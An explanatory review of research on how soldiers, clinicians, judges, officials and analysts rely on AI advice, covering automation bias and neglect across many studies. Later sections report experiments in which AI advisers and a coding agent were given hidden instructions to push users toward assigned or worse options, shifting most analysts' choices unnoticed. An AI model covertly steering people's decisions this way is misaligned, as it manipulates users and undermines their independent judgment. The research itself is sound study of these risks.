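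Orders also affect how much soldiers rely on AI advice. Participants in an experiment decide this for themselves, but Abraham's sources describe an army that had already decided it for its soldiers. Kahn and colleagues similarly note that standard procedures can tell staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. The resulting errors would come from the senior officers who wrote the procedures, even if no individual operator was biased. Horowitz and Kahn describe an example from 2003, when the Patriot air-defence system was involved in two accidents that killed three people. Its automated tracking and identification had failed, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

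The officers in Abraham's report apparently knew how often Lavender was wrong, so their trust in it may have roughly matched its accuracy. In the simulated nuclear crisis, by contrast, participants seem to have overestimated the AI because its record was faultless. A person who knows that one target in ten is an error can still approve them all if her commanders have accepted that rate, and training her to recognise automation bias would change little.

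Rules on civilian harm could have a similar effect. The Israeli participants were most reluctant to follow AI when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. In a survey, they could decide for themselves how much was too much. If an army's rules permit 15 civilian deaths to kill a low-ranking fighter, a strike that would make someone hesitate in a survey may look routine during the war.

Participants may also have been more careful because researchers were watching, as one commenter on Schneier's post suggested, and they probably did not face hundreds of cases a day. Israeli military officials told The Jerusalem Post that more mistakes can happen when people have less time to understand what is happening, as in a chaotic hostage rescue in June 2024.

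None of the experiments described here combined a long series of targets, orders about how much to check, and known errors among the recommendations. Such an experiment could show whether the Israeli personnel would stay cautious through a day of rapid approvals, but not how much destruction the systems add. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would cause meaningfully less destruction without the systems, or would still strike as many targets as their human analysts could find.

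## How doctors, judges and officials use advice in real cases

Hospitals and courts record what their staff decide, so researchers can study advice about real patients and defendants as well as invented ones. Some researchers have chosen at random who receives the advice. But the right decision in a real case is often unknown. Nobody learns whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have committed a crime if released, and a patient who recovers might have recovered without treatment. Most studies of professionals therefore have either real decisions or known right answers, but not both.

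### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi where patients usually see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Its decision-support system, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to the language model GPT-4o at several points in a visit. A green mark means that the model found no problem, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but does not have to follow.

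*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of one such system, AI Consult, with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Of the 103 clinical officers, 52 had AI Consult and 51 did not. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

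After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the system, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Before this adjustment, failures were more common with the system, probably because the two groups saw their patients at different clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the group with AI and only 24 to the group without. The researchers' best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Treatment failed for only about 20 patients in 1,000, so five fewer would be a worthwhile gain, but the trial was too small to confirm it. Detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

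Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. They rated 40 as neutral and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. Since the experts rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse, officers must have ignored at least 150 good ones. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases, which must include many where the officer followed only part of the advice.

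Underreliance was therefore the more common mistake with red alerts. With only 42 bad alerts, the trial provides little evidence about overreliance. The experts reviewed only cases that the system had flagged, so they could not detect omission errors.

Officers with AI Consult wrote better notes, and experts more often judged their recorded diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says she would have missed an infant's abnormal heart sound without the system's help. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. A benefit like that could easily fail to show up in a count of treatment failures within 14 days.

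An earlier study of AI Consult, by staff of Penda and OpenAI, had reported clearer gains. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the system. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinicians had the system, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But the system also prompts clinicians to complete their notes, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant.

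Penda's experience also suggests why officers ignored good advice. They had to request feedback from the first version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. While designing the current version, Penda found that advice often came too late if the system waited until the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward, so an officer may not follow the advice even if they believe it.

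### Doctors who received wrong advice

Bad advice was rare in the Kenyan clinics, so researchers who want to know how doctors respond to it usually have to introduce it deliberately. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult ChatGPT advice into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the patients. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

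Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose advice was altered to contain errors in three cases. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If all of it came from those three cases, the errors lowered physicians' scores on them by about 28 points.

That figure overstates the harm from wrong advice, because the trial had no group without AI. On the altered cases, physicians received wrong advice and also missed the right advice that the other group had. Suppose a physician would score 70% on such a case alone, 85% with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. Then 15 points of the 28-point difference would come from missing the right advice, not from automation bias. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals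 that did have a baseline, and in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below it.

The trial in Pakistan also can't show how much harm errors would do in a clinic, where they may be much less common. The altered group received wrong advice on half of its cases, while experts judged about 4% of the red alerts in Kenya unsafe or inappropriate. If each error lowered the score for a case by 28 points but only 4% of cases had errors, the average score would fall by about one point, though a few patients could still come to serious harm.

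Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is usually right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected right answers or not asked the questions that would have produced them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 with patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

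None of these experiments with invented patients could measure health outcomes.

### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how professionals combine advice with what they already know. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays of past patients and estimate the probability that each patient had certain conditions. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's estimates and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI had analysed only the X-ray. Most of the conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the average judgment of five chest specialists.

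The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its estimates moved their own towards them, but became no more accurate on average. Seeing the patient's clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. AI estimates that a condition was almost certainly absent made radiologists more accurate, while estimates in the middle range made them less accurate.

Distrust does not seem to explain this result. Only 16% of the radiologists surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate, and offering some of them a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Agarwal and colleagues instead examined how the radiologists weighed the evidence. They used odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. In simplified form, their model is:

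final odds = (own odds)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which that evidence should multiply the odds. Someone who weighs everything correctly gives a weight of 1 to both their own judgment (d) and the AI's evidence (b). The researchers estimated that d was 0.88 and b was 0.26 for the radiologists, who therefore gave their own judgment nearly full weight and the AI's evidence far too little. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses the radiologists' data alongside a new experiment, also reports automation neglect.

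Automation neglect wastes some of the value of good advice, but a person who makes only this mistake still adjusts their judgment in the right direction. Automation neglect therefore cannot explain why some predictions made the radiologists less accurate. The model that fitted the data best included a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, although they and the AI had examined the same X-ray, so they counted some of the evidence twice.

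Suppose 20% of patients have a certain lung condition, so the odds before anyone examines the X-ray are 0.25. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, or odds of 1. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 50%. Its odds are four times the starting odds, so if she treated its estimate as independent evidence and gave it full weight, her odds would rise from 1 to 4 and her probability to 80%. But the AI's estimate is based only on the shadow she has already taken into account, so she should stay at 50%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would end up at about 59%, which is too high even though she gave the AI's evidence less than full weight.

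Double-counting can even move her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI's estimate is only 30%. This is higher than the 20% she would expect for an average patient, so she treats it as further evidence of disease and raises her own estimate to about 53%. But if the AI analysed the same shadow and its estimate was lower than hers, she should probably lower hers. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their estimates after seeing AI predictions between 20% and 60%, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.

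In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, when one person was right and the AI was wrong, a second person who had not seen the AI's answer gave the same wrong answer as the AI 53% of the time. Agreement between a person and an AI is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems, because both can make the same mistake. Agreement was also weak confirmation when military reviewers checked a target against the outdated record it had come from.

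Clinical history helped the radiologists because it was new information, but they did not combine it well with the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction. The experiment did not test whether longer training or experience would help. It also used past cases, so it could not measure effects on patients.

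### Five years of scans for blood clots

Radiologists at a large American health system had much longer to get used to their AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked 117,063 scans that 389 radiologists had checked for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The AI moved scans with a suspected clot to the top of the queue and highlighted the suspicious area.

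Radiologists agreed with the AI in 84% of cases where it flagged a clot and 97% of cases where it did not. The hospitals did not record what the radiologists thought before they saw the AI's result, so these rates don't measure how often they followed its advice.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate stabilised. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or may have begun to defer to it without enough checking. To tell which, we would need to know how many flags were wrong. At a 12% rejection rate, radiologists were still rejecting some correct flags if 5% were wrong, but were accepting many false alarms if 20% were wrong.

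The fall may also partly reflect a change in who read the scans. The number of scans rose by 16%, while the number each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. If both figures cover the same period, about 40% fewer radiologists were reading these scans in a typical month. Those who remained may have been more specialised, or more willing to accept the AI's flags from the start.

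Follow-up scans provide only limited evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54% of cases that the second scan showed no clot. The first diagnosis may have been wrong, but doctors normally treat such patients with blood thinners, so the clot may have gone by the second scan. Only 3.8% of patients had a follow-up scan, and they were probably not typical.

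Death rates at 30 days, 90 days and one year were roughly the same before and after the AI came into use. This makes a large harm or benefit less likely, but the study was observational, so changes in the patients or their treatment could have hidden a smaller effect.

### Judges and risk scores

Courts in many parts of the United States give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. A judge can use it to decide whether to release a defendant before trial or require cash bail, a deposit the defendant must pay to be released. To learn whether the score improves these decisions, researchers can calculate it for every defendant but show it to the judge only in randomly chosen cases.

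In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024) developed a method for analysing such a trial. They count a decision as correct if the judge imposes cash bail on a defendant who would otherwise have, for example, committed an offence, or releases one who would not. But nobody can observe what a defendant who received cash bail would have done without it.

Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Without the score, judges release 700 people without cash bail, of whom 560 stay out of trouble. With the score, they release 720, of whom 580 stay out of trouble. In both groups, 140 of those released get into trouble. Because the groups are random, each should contain about the same number of people, H, who would stay out of trouble if released. Judges without the score impose unnecessary cash bail on H − 560 people,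 and judges with it on H − 580. Whatever the value of H, about 20 fewer people face unnecessary bail with the score. This reasoning assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

The method is less useful for measuring how well the score would perform by itself. When a judge imposes cash bail on someone who would have been released based on the score, no record shows how that release would have turned out, so researchers can often calculate only a range for the score's accuracy.

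In their trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the score did not make their decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that following the score alone would have done worse than leaving the decision to the judge. An earlier analysis of a trial of the same kind of score, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), found that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions.

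*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined another court, in a US city, using cases in which bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

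The more successful judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to striking events. An average across all the judges would hide this group and make overriding look like it was always a mistake, although some judges chose better than others when to override. The two studies don't necessarily conflict about algorithms in general, because they covered different courts and scores, and Angelova and colleagues looked specifically at overrides.

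Not every departure from a score is an error, however. Stevenson and Doleac studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. The scores did not produce the expected gains in public safety. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), one cost of following the scores strictly would have been longer sentences for young defendants relative to others. Researchers can use reoffending rates to check a prediction, but not to determine whether a sentence was right, because a judge may believe that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think that youth is a reason for a shorter sentence.

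Over time, the Virginia judges relied less on the scores, while the radiologists rejected fewer of the AI's flags. The judges may have had fewer chances to see a score proved right, since reoffending can take years, or they may have decided that the scores did not reflect what they wanted a sentence to achieve. In *Man and Machine*, a research review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also find large gaps in research on how judges' responses differ between individuals and circumstances.

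### Officials who follow advice that fits a stereotype

People may also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits what they already believe. Researchers in public administration call this selective adherence. It is often reasonable, because a surprising claim needs more evidence than an expected one. But if the belief is a stereotype about a group, selective adherence can lead an official to treat members of that group unfairly, even when the system is equally accurate for everyone.

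Suppose a fraud-detection system flags 100 benefit claims from each of two groups, and 20 flags in each group are wrong. An official who suspects one group accepts 90% of the flags about it and 60% of the flags about the other, whether the flags are right or wrong. She wrongly accuses 18 people in the group she suspects and 12 in the other, and she misses 8 real frauds in the first group and 32 in the second. Across both groups, she accepts 75% of the right flags and 75% of the wrong ones. These combined rates show that she can't tell right flags from wrong ones, but they don't show that she treats the groups differently.

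Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. In two of them, with 605 and 904 members of the public, participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. In the larger of the two, they were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, so replacing the algorithm with a human adviser would not have removed this bias.

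The remaining experiment involved 1,345 civil servants, who showed no selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of such bias. Professional training could also explain the difference, or the civil servants may have been careful because they realised what the experiment was testing. The decisions were hypothetical, so the result does not show how officials would behave with hundreds of real claims to process.

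Ugale (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, describes similar risks among American fraud examiners, who may rely too much on an AI's risk score or favour familiar patterns of fraud. He argues that agencies should run pilots and audits to examine both how accurate these tools are and how staff use them, but he reports no experiment of his own.

Fieldwork in public agencies suggests another problem that such pilots would need to look for. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* summarises Brayne and Christin's observations of a large urban police department and a criminal court. Staff often resisted algorithmic tools, and where they adopted them, they tended to exercise their discretion in less visible parts of the organisation. An agency that recorded only whether staff accepted each recommendation could miss this. For example, an officer might accept every score but choose which cases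 to enter into the system.

### Experience, caseload and liability

Professional knowledge can help people reject wrong advice, but the benefit may take years to appear. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, only the very experienced radiologists did much better than the rest when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez reports that moderately experienced radiologists rated 25% of those mammograms correctly, barely more than inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

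In another study, though, radiologists' experience had no clear relationship with how often they accepted AI flags for blood clots. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis of their data, which found that neither experience nor accuracy without AI reliably predicted who would benefit from it. Another analysis found larger gains among radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy. This makes sense, because radiologists who know when they are likely to be wrong can rely on the AI only in those cases.

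Professionals also reject a lot of right advice, as the Kenyan alerts and the bail overrides show. Lay people do the same, so professional pride may not be the reason. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, which covered both groups, people rejected most of the right advice that contradicted their first answer. None of the studies in this section gave professionals and lay people identical cases and advice, so we cannot tell from them how much of the difference between studies is due to expertise.

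Some of the reasons professionals have for following or ignoring advice don't apply to participants in an online experiment. A clinical officer with a queue of patients may ignore a good suggestion because acting on it takes time. Penda found that clinicians might start ignoring alerts altogether if the system issued too many. A busy radiologist might accept a flag because rejecting it takes longer. The officer and the radiologist could each do this without any change in how much they trust the system.

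Professionals may also worry about who will be blamed for a mistake. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a change in Kentucky that helps separate the effect of this worry from the effect of the information in a score. Bail judges there already saw risk scores, and from June 2011 they also received recommendations, but only for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off (Plausibly Exogenous, 2023, *Algorithmic Help*, a summary of the study). Albright found that recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

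Judges had the scores with or without the recommendations, so better predictions cannot easily explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendations reduced the blame judges would face for mistakes. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the official recommendation had been to release. A judge might therefore follow a recommendation without believing it was more accurate than her own judgment.

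The same reasoning could apply to a radiologist who thinks that a flag for a blood clot is wrong. If she rejects it and the patient dies of a clot, there will be a record of the software's warning. Agarwal and colleagues tested the related idea that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction but not to lower them. Their data did not support it, because radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. But those radiologists were assessing past cases for an experiment, so a missed diagnosis could not have led to a lawsuit.

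## How language models and agents shape judgment calls

Software that scores risk or marks fractures on medical images answers one question, which somebody chose before installing it. A language model will answer almost any question fluently, including those it has no good basis for answering. It also gives arguments for its answers, and an agent often describes the options before the person has thought about them.

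How often people follow AI advice reveals little about how it shapes their judgment calls. Most experiments on AI advice do not let participants decline to answer, though that is sometimes the best choice. Many choices in expert work also have no right answer, so nobody can classify advice about them as right or wrong.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle or the vehicle a character drives, and could decline to answer any of them. Some also had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had picked details that online text rarely mentions, and the model's answers were almost all wrong.

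In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside each question, and people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

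In two of the experiments, some participants got a reminder before every question that a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. The table shows the results of one of these experiments, which had 843 participants. The share of wrong answers is 100% minus the other two shares.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payments | 28% | 40% | 32% |
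| AI, no payments | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, with payments | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| AI, with payments | 16% | 76% | 8% |

Without payments, the share of questions answered wrongly was 47 percentage points higher among people with AI. About 30 of those points came from questions that people without AI declined to answer, and the other 17 from questions they got right. So some participants must have given up answers they knew, or could have worked out, for a wrong suggestion from the AI. The scoring may exaggerate this a little, since "a car" counted as a right answer to the question about the vehicle, while the model's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, presumably got no credit.

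People with AI were also much more confident. In an experiment that asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, people in the condition without payments averaged 75.9 with AI and 29.6 without it, although those with AI were right only about a third as often.

Across the three experiments that used them, the payments raised the accuracy of people with AI by five to seven percentage points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would do less to get people with AI to decline questions, but found no sign of this. People with AI still answered far too often, though. Under the payment rule, answering pays only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. At the rates in the table, people without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and people with AI about 36 cents.

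When Shaw and Nave combined a bonus with feedback, people rejected wrong advice about twice as often. Marcoccia and colleagues changed only the payments and got a smaller improvement, which may mean that feedback accounted for much of the improvement Shaw and Nave found. The difference may also come from the tasks, because people could solve Shaw and Nave's puzzles by thinking harder, but that wouldn't help them when Marcoccia and colleagues asked about the colour of a turtle they had never seen.

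### What wrong advice can and cannot show

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's greater willingness to answer cannot have been sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was nearly always wrong. But the participants did not know that, and the researchers never told them which model they were using. Many people have chatbots that do well on questions like these. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the six questions, all three got the vehicle question wrong but were often right about the rest. Someone who assumed the AI in the experiment was about as good had a fair reason to use its answers.

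The experiments show that most people stop saying they don't know when a model gives them a fluent answer without a sound basis. They cannot show whether access to AI does more good than harm, because that depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model had been right on most of the questions, the same behaviour would have earned participants money. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is usually right.

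A conversational model can also change what people prefer. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions, such as buying a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote a worse option. Most participants still called these advisers helpful, although the advice multiplied the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions.

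Sabour and colleagues could call the shift a mistake because they had designed each decision to have one best option out of four. In much professional work, no option is clearly best.

### Data analysts and a one-sided agent

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial on choices of this kind. The researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a policy or treatment has caused, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to roll out or discontinue an advisory programme for its members. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3–4% but had not said how to measure productivity. The analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs the code for an analysis.

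Each analyst had to make four choices before reaching a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options.

| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time on enrolled farms and other farms | Compare enrolled farms with others, adjusting for known differences |
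| Farms the estimate covers | Enrolled farms | All members' farms |
| Weight of each farm | All farms equal | Larger producers count for more |

An expert could defend either option in each row, but the two options can lead to different recommendations. Suppose farms in the programme harvest 6% more per hectare but spend 5% more on seed and fertiliser. Their yield per unit of cost rises by only about 1%, so the programme passes the board's test on yield per hectare but fails it on yield per unit of cost. According to a Chinese press account, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), each of the four choices could move the estimate in the experiment by several percentage points.

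For each participant and each choice, one coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and another determined its side for the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned side, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants guessed that the agent had an assigned side.

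The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. A coin flip had decided which option the agent favoured, regardless of the farms or the analysts' own views, so an analyst who ignored the agent would have matched it about half the time. Any higher rate must come from the agent's influence, even though neither option was right. Unlike most measures of reliance, this method doesn't need a first answer from the analyst.

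The 86% does include choices that would have matched by luck. If the agent's preference settled a share q of the choices, and analysts matched the coin half the time on the others, then

q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.86

which makes q equal to 0.72. So the coin flip decided about 72% of the choices, assuming that nobody picked an option because the agent opposed it. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same effect as 72 percentage points.

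Many analysts probably had no view for the agent to change. KIberblick reports that in 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side. In 39%, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when the agent argued against a side analysts had already taken, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed with them.

KIberblick compares the agent to the first person to propose a number in a meeting, whose proposal tends to pull later ones towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it also happens without AI. No group in the trial worked with a human colleague who argued for one side, so the trial cannot show whether an agent has more influence than a well-prepared colleague would.

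### From the analysis to the recommendation

The agent had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation. When it argued for one policy instead of the other, the share of people who recommended that policy changed by an estimated 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069).

By that stage, however, the agent had already influenced the choices behind each analyst's estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues used only the agent's assigned preferences to predict whether each analyst would recommend rolling the programme out or discontinuing it. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 61% if they had always predicted the more common recommendation. Four coin flips give 16 possible combinations of preferences on the earlier choices, so only about three analysts shared each combination, and the prediction needs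 testing on new people. If it holds up, an organisation that asks people to approve only an agent's final recommendation will miss most of the agent's influence.

The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed that influence either. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI does not fully measure how much it influenced them.

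Someone who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as the reason for a decision without saying where it came from, so the analysts were not necessarily hiding anything or deceiving themselves. They also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Still, a manager who reads two reports with the same reasoning could easily assume that two people had reached the same view independently.

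### How far to trust the trial

Researchers register their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they cannot adjust them to fit the results. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs only after 17 participants had started. The delay matters little for the 86%, which is too far from 50% to be explained by small changes in the analysis, but it matters more for a borderline result such as the effect on the recommendation.

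The trial tested Claude Code, which is made by Anthropic, the company that published the research in *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). The main finding is unfavorable to the product, but another comparison in the study is more favorable. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, 55% of the analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

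Only 11 people worked without the agent, so 55% means six of them. The 11 had chosen not to use it, according to 新智元. People who decline the agent may be less experienced in this kind of programming, or may differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how many flaws the agent prevented.

The researchers had told the agent to take sides, and an agent without such instructions might present the options more evenly. The trial used one task with artificial data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and an agricultural economist with firm views about how to measure yields might be harder to sway. IT之家 reports that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. However, a sample of 50 could reveal only large differences.

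Expertise did seem to help in a smaller study. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more work completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study cannot prove that delegation caused the errors.

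The two studies are compatible because they concern different weaknesses in an analysis. An expert can find the error in an invalid solution by checking it, but there is no error to find in the choice of yield per hectare, so the expert has to notice that another choice was possible.

### One analyst and many

An analyst who follows the agent on such choices could be acting sensibly. If both options are defensible, accepting the agent's preference saves time without reducing accuracy. People also normally hope their colleagues will change their minds after hearing an honest argument.

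This defence works best if the analyst realises that the choice was close. The cooperative's board would surely want to know that one reasonable measure favours the programme and another does not, because deciding whether land or money is the scarce resource is more the board's job than the analyst's. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and analysts often did not ask.

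The defence is weaker when many analysts use the same model. Suppose 100 analysts each study the cooperative's data and are equally likely to choose either option at each of the four steps. There are 16 possible combinations, so only about six analysts would make any particular set of four choices. The board would see from the variation in their estimates that the answer depends on how one does the analysis. If all 100 instead used agents that recommend the same four choices, and each analyst followed the recommendation 86% of the time at every step, about 55 would make all four recommended choices, since 0.86 to the fourth power is 0.55. The board might take that majority for independent confirmation, when it came largely from one model.

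Statisticians worried about choices in data analysis long before they had AI agents. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) explains that researchers' prior beliefs can affect how they measure and model data, which leads to more false findings even if nobody intends to mislead. Giving several independent teams the same data and question can expose the problem by showing how far their results differ. If the teams use the same agent, their results may agree more without being any more certain.

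In the trial, coin flips determined which options each analyst's agent favored, so the agents' preferences differed between analysts. Ordinary users of a model would all get an agent with the same preferences. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs, according to KIberblick. An agent that wasn't told to argue for those options might persuade fewer people, but any influence it had would push nearly all users toward the same choices.

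Some fields may already depend heavily on one tool. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists conducted in February and March 2026. Only 20% regularly used coding agents, though 39% of economists used them. Of the regular users, 86% used Claude Code. The survey may overstate Claude Code's share because it was part of a study that offered participants access to Claude, which may have attracted people who already liked it.

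Using several language models could preserve some variety. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (Alizadeh, 2026) compares repeated runs of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on a social science study. Under their default instructions, Claude Code fitted an average of about 55 statistical models per run and Codex about 18. Researchers who use different agents may therefore pick up different habits. But if nearly everyone in a field used one of two or three agents, there would still be far fewer approaches than if hundreds of researchers decided for themselves.

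### Judging advice without a right answer

Researchers can identify overreliance or underreliance only if they know whether the advice was right. Neither term applies to an analyst who accepts the agent's argument for using yield per hectare as the measure, because that advice was neither right nor wrong. Researchers can measure how much the agent changed people's choices, but not whether it improved them, so a remedy that halved the agent's influence would not necessarily lead to better choices.

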